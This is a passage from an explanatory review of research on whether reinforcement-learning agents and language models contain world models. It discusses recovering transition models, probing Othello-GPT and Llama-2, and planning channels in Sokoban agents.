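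The low error is less impressive than it looks, because the candidate model started out predicting roughly no movement, which is probably a decent guess over one short time step. The tests on new goals are more convincing. Policies trained inside the recovered model were close to optimal at bringing the joints to a requested speed, although the original agent had only been given goals about position.

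The researchers also trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes. P-learning recovered more accurate models from the agents that performed better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and model accuracy. This doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, because more accurate Q-values would improve both the agent's actions and the model that P-learning recovers from those values.

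### What an agent understands and what it values

Armstrong distinguished Q-learning from using a model. That distinction largely holds for an agent with a single goal. Letcher and colleagues proved that in some environments the transition model can't be recovered from any single reward function, even given the Q-values of every possible policy at every discount rate. With enough goals, though, the Q-values, rewards and policies together contain the same information as the transition model.

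This makes it possible to separate an agent's model of the world from its goals. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent had goals about position and the other had goals about speed. The transition models recovered from them were almost identical, and about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have learned the same errors, but some of the similarity could also come from P-learning, which used the same kind of network and starting guess for both.

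In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for understanding in an agent with one reward function. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and earned a point the first time it reached each of 22 achievements. One of these was mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and edited them to remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the agent's estimate of future reward was highest when both were present. The same test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave the same result in 87.7% of cases, and the agent valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3%.

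So the value function reflects some of the game's rules, at least in the one training run that Naderi and colleagues examined. But they didn't recover a transition model, and the agent could rank these states correctly just by associating the combination of a diamond and an iron pickaxe with a coming reward.

The study also shows that value estimates can hide what an agent knows. Carrying more items usually lowered the agent's estimate, apparently because a full inventory means it has already collected most of the available rewards. As a result, when stone was in view, the agent typically gave the state a lower value if it had the wood pickaxe needed to mine the stone. That comparison alone might suggest that the agent didn't know what the pickaxe was for.

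### Containing a model without using it

None of these results shows that an agent plans with its model. A table of straight-line distances between towns contains enough information to draw a map of them, apart from its orientation, but someone can find the nearest town from the table without drawing the map. Similarly, an agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value without simulating what will happen next. Richens and colleagues give the same caveat about their theorem. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent, as they have done with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

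The theorems don't show where the model is either. Since a network computes its policy from its activations, Richens and colleagues conclude that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode the model too. But their procedure combines the agent's responses to many goals, and the network works on one goal at a time, so the information could be spread over hundreds of separate runs, with no complete model in any of them. Armstrong hoped to find a model that the rest of the network uses, and these results don't guarantee that one exists.

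Recovery also requires a list of the possible states and the agent's goals or rewards. Researchers usually have both for an artificial agent they trained themselves. For people, the need to know the goals is a serious problem. Armstrong wanted to find a person's mental model in order to learn their values, but these methods only work if those values are already known.

A person's mental model may also be wrong, and the theorem's procedure recovers the real transition probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the beliefs if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, but people often don't act that way.

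## How is a model found inside a network, and when does a find count?

Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices or Q-values does not show where the model is in the network. To locate it, researchers usually start by training a probe, but a probe can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to whether the network has a model.

### Four criteria

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed four conditions for a model found inside a network to count. A simple function, usually a linear one, must be able to read the model from the activations, because a complicated probe might compute the answer itself. The network must have learned the model, meaning that no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. The model must be emergent, meaning that the output does not already reveal it. It must also be causal, meaning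 that changing it changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when they fixed the neuron's value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

A find counts only if the network learned the model, and a probe can succeed without that. For example, two successive angles of a pendulum give its approximate speed, so if a network is given both, a probe that finds the speed in its activations may only be reading information that was in the input. The planetary-orbit probes need to be checked for this too, because that network also saw runs of past positions.

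Armstrong's question-answering scheme makes it hard to show that a world model emerged on its own. If training rewards a network for reporting the number of spaceships, the network has to represent that number somewhere, so finding it is no surprise. The informative test is to change the internal count and see whether the network plays differently. If changing the count from three to four alters the network's answer but not its moves, in a game where the number of ships matters, the network probably doesn't use that count to choose its moves.

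The definition covers only state models, so a network could meet all four conditions and have no transition model. The definition also depends on what is inside the network, not on how well the network performs. Li and colleagues would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicted every position from a lookup table. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, however, would apply to a table if it listed good enough choices for enough goals.

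### Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a state model inside a network used the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 a team led by Kenneth Li studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, without being shown the board.

Nonlinear probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for linear probes. When the researchers edited the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the edited board.

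In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were much better at reading whether a disc belonged to the player about to move than whether it was black or white. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's. If the network stores "mine" and "theirs", a probe for color has to combine that label with whose turn it is, which a linear function can't do.

How much these scores mean depends on how well one could do without working out the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training decoders on simple summaries of the moves. The fullest summary recorded whether each square had been played on, by which player and how long ago, but left out all flips. Decoders trained on it reached an accuracy of about 0.80, compared with 0.46 for guessing.

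Garg calls this 0.80 the floor. The ceiling is the best possible score given the whole input, which for Othello is 1 because the moves determine the board. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| What the probe reads | Type of probe | Accuracy | Floor | Normalised score |
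|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white scores lower than a decoder that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network has worked out the board. The decoder that set this floor was more powerful than the probe, but even a linear decoder reached 0.76 on the same summary. The result for "mine" and "theirs" is much stronger, recovering 92% of the headroom. Since the summary leaves out only the flips, this means that the activations contain nearly all of the flips' effects.

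To keep track of the board, the network has to apply the flipping rule, in some form, to moves already made. This is still evidence only of a state model, since none of these probes tests whether the network works out how a possible future move would change the board. Other studies found that Othello-GPT relies partly on brittle rules of thumb, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Places and directions in language models

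Armstrong guessed that GPT-3 might already contain something like an internal model. Researchers have since tested similar ideas on language models whose activations they can inspect. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could read a place's coordinates from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 as it processed the place's name.

But place names contain a lot of information about location. Garg predicted the coordinates of places around the world from spelling alone, with an R² of 0.61. The probes scored 0.88 on a small version of Llama-2 and 0.91 on a large one. If the maximum possible score is 1, they closed 70% and 77% of the gap between spelling and that maximum. Within New York City, spelling scored 0.33 and the probes only 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes may have picked up little more than borough names and street numbers there.

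A player has to keep track of a changing situation, unlike someone recalling where cities are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this kind of tracking by giving 250 sets of walking directions, as text, to ten models trained on both text and images. Probes could tell whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the starting point with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.67 for always giving the more common answer.

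In most of these models the probes worked best at the first layer, which suggests that much of the answer can be read from the wording. Zhang and colleagues didn't compute a baseline from the text alone. The results for distance are a little more convincing, because the probes worked best in late layers. They classified whether the walker ended up further away than usual with an accuracy of 0.66 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

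One of the models, Emu3, had the highest probe score for direction, but it correctly answered only 12–18% of the questions about whether the walker returned to the start. These were yes-or-no questions, so Emu3 probably often failed to give a usable answer. Armstrong's guess looks at least partly right for state models, but a language model can contain the relevant facts and still not use them.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

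The closest match to Armstrong's plan is work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent with a design called DRC. The agent does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Its activations form grids that match the board, so each square has its own 32 numbers in each of three layers.

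The researchers trained linear probes to read two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board directly, so the answers weren't simply available in the input. They weren't available in the output either, because it specified only the next move. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares' activations as well barely helped, so the information about each square was mostly stored at that square.

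Together, the probes' outputs traced routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several of these routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent started on an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

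They then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern of activations that the probe associated with "never" to each square on the short route, and also added the pattern for the first step or push of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

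| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, though some worked much better than others, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the long one more attractive. The box interventions in the third layer are the most convincing because random patterns almost never worked there. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan read by the probes also switched to the long route, so the edits seem to have done more than block a move.

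### A transition model in the connections

A plan is a list of future actions, and to build a good one an agent needs some knowledge of what those actions do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found part of that knowledge in another DRC agent. They sorted all 96 of its channels by hand. Each channel is a grid with one number per square, and in 59 of them high values marked the path that a box or the agent would take. Many of these 59 stood for a single direction, so a high value in a "right" channel meant that a box on that square would go right.

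When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing fewer channels doesn't explain the smaller drop, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

Richens and colleagues point out that when people choose what a probe should look for, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. This is less of a concern for Taufeeque and colleagues' results, because they read the plan directly from the channels. Changing the box channels redirected the agent's next move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when using a probe.

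The transition model is in the kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. If a "right" channel has a high value on one square, a kernel raises its value on the next square to the right, where the push would leave the box. Other kernels work backwards from the targets or let a path turn a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. The kernels therefore represent where a push sends a box and which pushes are impossible.

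In this agent, Armstrong's search among the neurons could have found the plan but not the rule that extends it, because the rule is in the weights. The researchers tested their explanation by making the kernels 1.4 times stronger, which helped the agent hold longer paths in place. It then solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

These results answer Armstrong's questions fairly clearly, at least for Sokoban. The plan is localised on the board but spread over many channels. It changes as the agent computes, but its representation is stable across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other agents trained from different random starting points. The agent also reuses components, since the kernels that extend good paths also remove bad ones.

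DRC's design makes all this easier to find, because a fact about a square has an obvious place in the network. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design. It is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

The path channels also mix the model with something like values. Targets raise their activations and obstacles lower them, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to Q-values. But unlike Q-values, the activations don't weaken on longer paths, even though the agent loses 0.1 points of reward with every step. The agent usually prefers short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. Someone who searched the activations for a stored preference for short paths would not find one. This could be a problem for Armstrong's larger project, because some preferences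 may exist only in how a network makes its decisions.

### Readable but not necessarily used

Even when designers build a network to model its environment, they may not know what it represents. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next frames of Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, probes read the paddle's position almost perfectly. A probe on the raw pixels did too, so this result isn't evidence that the networks learned it. The ball's horizontal position was a better test, because a probe on the raw pixels did worse than always guessing the average. Probes on the networks scored an R² of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. For the ball's height, they scored below 0.6 on both networks.

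Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations in the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed its predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the network uses the information encoded in those directions. But Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang also didn't compare the results with pushes in random directions, and a big enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions.

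Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their networks predicted the motion of two colliding discs. They edited a network's activations once to represent a change in one disc's velocity, then let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations. To pass, the predictions had to match what would have happened if the disc's velocity had changed that way. The method passed on two of three newly trained networks, while random edits of the same size passed on none.

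Edits to a disc's position failed the controls, perhaps partly because the training data included examples with altered velocities. The velocity result is still good evidence about transition models, because the edit had to carry through the network's predictions of what happens next.

Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap between what probes can read and what the model uses in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. In the part of its internal representation associated with interpreting images, probes distinguished navigation questions from logic questions with an accuracy of at least 0.999. However, when they removed the direction that separated text from images, performance did not drop more on navigation and similar tasks than on logic tasks. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 percentage points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on the logic tasks.

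The near-perfect score is less impressive because the two kinds of question use different words. When Zhang and colleagues instead probed for the walker's final position, using only navigation questions, the accuracy was 0.825. BAGEL may still use this information even though the interventions failed. The probes could use all the activations, while the interventions removed only a small part of them, and spatial information may be mixed with information the model needs for everything else.

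### The circularity objection

Richens and colleagues raise a more basic objection to intervention tests, in which researchers conclude that a network has a model if it responds to an edit as though the world had changed in the same way. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent can adapt well to a wide enough range of changes only if it has a causal model, which represents what causes what. A test that assumes the agent will adapt may therefore assume that the agent has a model, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

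This isn't a serious problem, because researchers measure the adaptation rather than assume it, and it often fails to appear. The position edits and the edits to BAGEL both failed. The Sokoban agent could have ignored its altered plan or become stuck. That test also didn't require the agent to act well, since success meant taking a worse route than usual.

Edited activations may be unlike anything the network produces in normal use. This objection is stronger when an intervention fails, because an agent with a good model might still respond badly to such activations. It also limits what a success can establish. The Sokoban interventions show that the agent follows its internal plan when it has two routes to choose from, but not that it has a causal model of the whole game.
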